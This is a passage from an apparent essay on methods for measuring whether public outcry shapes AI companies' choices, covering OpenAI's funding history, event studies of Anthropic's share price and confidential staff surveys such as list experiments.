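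In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk was disgusted, and Microsoft dropped the publicity. Musk said that not looking like a tool of Microsoft's marketing was worth "way more than $50M". But the new terms seem to have been worth about as much to OpenAI as the old ones, so it never had to give up anything like that sum to protect its reputation, which made Musk's claim easier to make.

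OpenAI's need for money was a harder test. In January 2018 Brockman called the "moral high ground" the organisation's "biggest tool" and wrote that keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit. But Fortune (2026) quotes his private notes from autumn 2017, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that if OpenAI promised to stay a nonprofit and changed its structure three months later, the promise would have been a lie. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new structure that let investors earn a limited profit. Altman later told Musk that OpenAI's leaders had seen no alternative, given the capital it needed.

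By 2020 Altman was dealing with a similar complaint partly through publicity. After OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk warned in text messages described by The Verge that it wasn't a winning approach to be, or at least appear, hypocritical. Altman defended the deal as the best way to get billions of dollars and added that OpenAI had finally hired a full-time public-relations person.

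These messages are better evidence of motives than a press release, but most date from when OpenAI was a small research group with few or no customers, so they reveal little about how it responds to 900 million users. The selection is also biased, because lawyers picked the exhibits to win an argument about broken promises and OpenAI chose which emails to publish. The trial may also have made future messages less revealing, since executives who have seen a colleague's diary quoted in court will probably be more careful about what they write down.

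### Share prices

Once a company's shares trade publicly, researchers can estimate how much investors expect a controversy to cost it. King and Sarah Soule did this for protests with an event study, which subtracts the change expected from the rest of the market:

**Abnormal return = actual change − expected change**

Researchers can now try this method on Anthropic, which priced its first public shares at $83 each, with trading due to start on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026).

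Anthropic's second day of trading shows how such a study could go wrong. The shares fell by more than 10%, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, but investors were selling AI companies in general. If similar companies had fallen by 9% that day (an invented figure), only about one percentage point of the fall would have been specific to Anthropic.

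The shares rose on 30 November after Amodei announced the training delay, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because part of the news was old. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported on 19 November that the company's prospectus disclosed a delay, apparently the same one. Investors could already have taken it into account, so the rise may have been a response to something else in Amodei's essay or to unrelated news.

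Amodei's essay came too late to help sell the shares, but the prospectus, which investors could read before the sale, mentioned a delay. The date of the essay is therefore not good evidence that Anthropic acted entirely on its own judgement, though the company may have done so.

Event studies usually use months of earlier trading to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and Anthropic didn't yet have that much trading history. They also measure how investors respond to a controversy, not how executives do. Linking the two would require following many controversies and checking whether companies conceded more after larger falls in their share price.

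### Companies facing the same outcry

Another method is to compare companies that a campaign affected with similar ones that it didn't. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse's *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010) does this for campaigns in the 1990s against low pay in Indonesian factories that supplied brands such as Nike. It compares wage growth in the industries and districts that activists targeted with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. Wages rose much more at the targeted factories. A rise in the national minimum wage or a boom in exports could also have raised pay, but the comparison removes any effect that was the same for all the factories.

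The dispute over military AI allows one rough comparison of this kind, because OpenAI faced a user revolt and Google didn't. But two companies are far too few to show that the revolt caused the difference in outcomes.

A scandal that damaged trust in every chatbot at once would allow a better test. If customers' opinions drive companies' decisions, companies that sell mostly to households should concede more than those that sell mostly to businesses. If insiders' judgement drives them, how much each company concedes should depend on how many of its employees were alarmed, regardless of who its customers were.

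### Confidential surveys of staff

That test would require knowing what employees think, and open letters are a poor guide to that. Two years after the Project Maven protests, a research centre at Georgetown University surveyed American AI professionals about working on projects funded by the Pentagon. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that most of them felt positive or neutral about such work. This suggests that anyone who judged AI professionals by the Maven letter would have thought them more hostile to the military than they were. It doesn't mean Google misjudged its own staff, since the survey covered the wider industry.

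Employees of a frontier company might worry that managers could trace even an anonymous answer to them. Researchers can reduce that worry with a list experiment. They show half the staff four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "We should delay our next model". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so the researchers usually can't tell what any particular person thinks about the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of staff probably agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs large groups, because the random difference between two small ones could easily be bigger than 0.3.

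Timing matters as much as secrecy, because people asked after a decision may wrongly remember having agreed with it. An outside organisation could survey staff every few months, keep the results sealed until the company announced a decision, and then compare them with opinion polls from the same weeks. It could also ask employees which plans their teams had dropped for fear of a backlash, so that researchers could learn about them without waiting for another lawsuit to reveal them.
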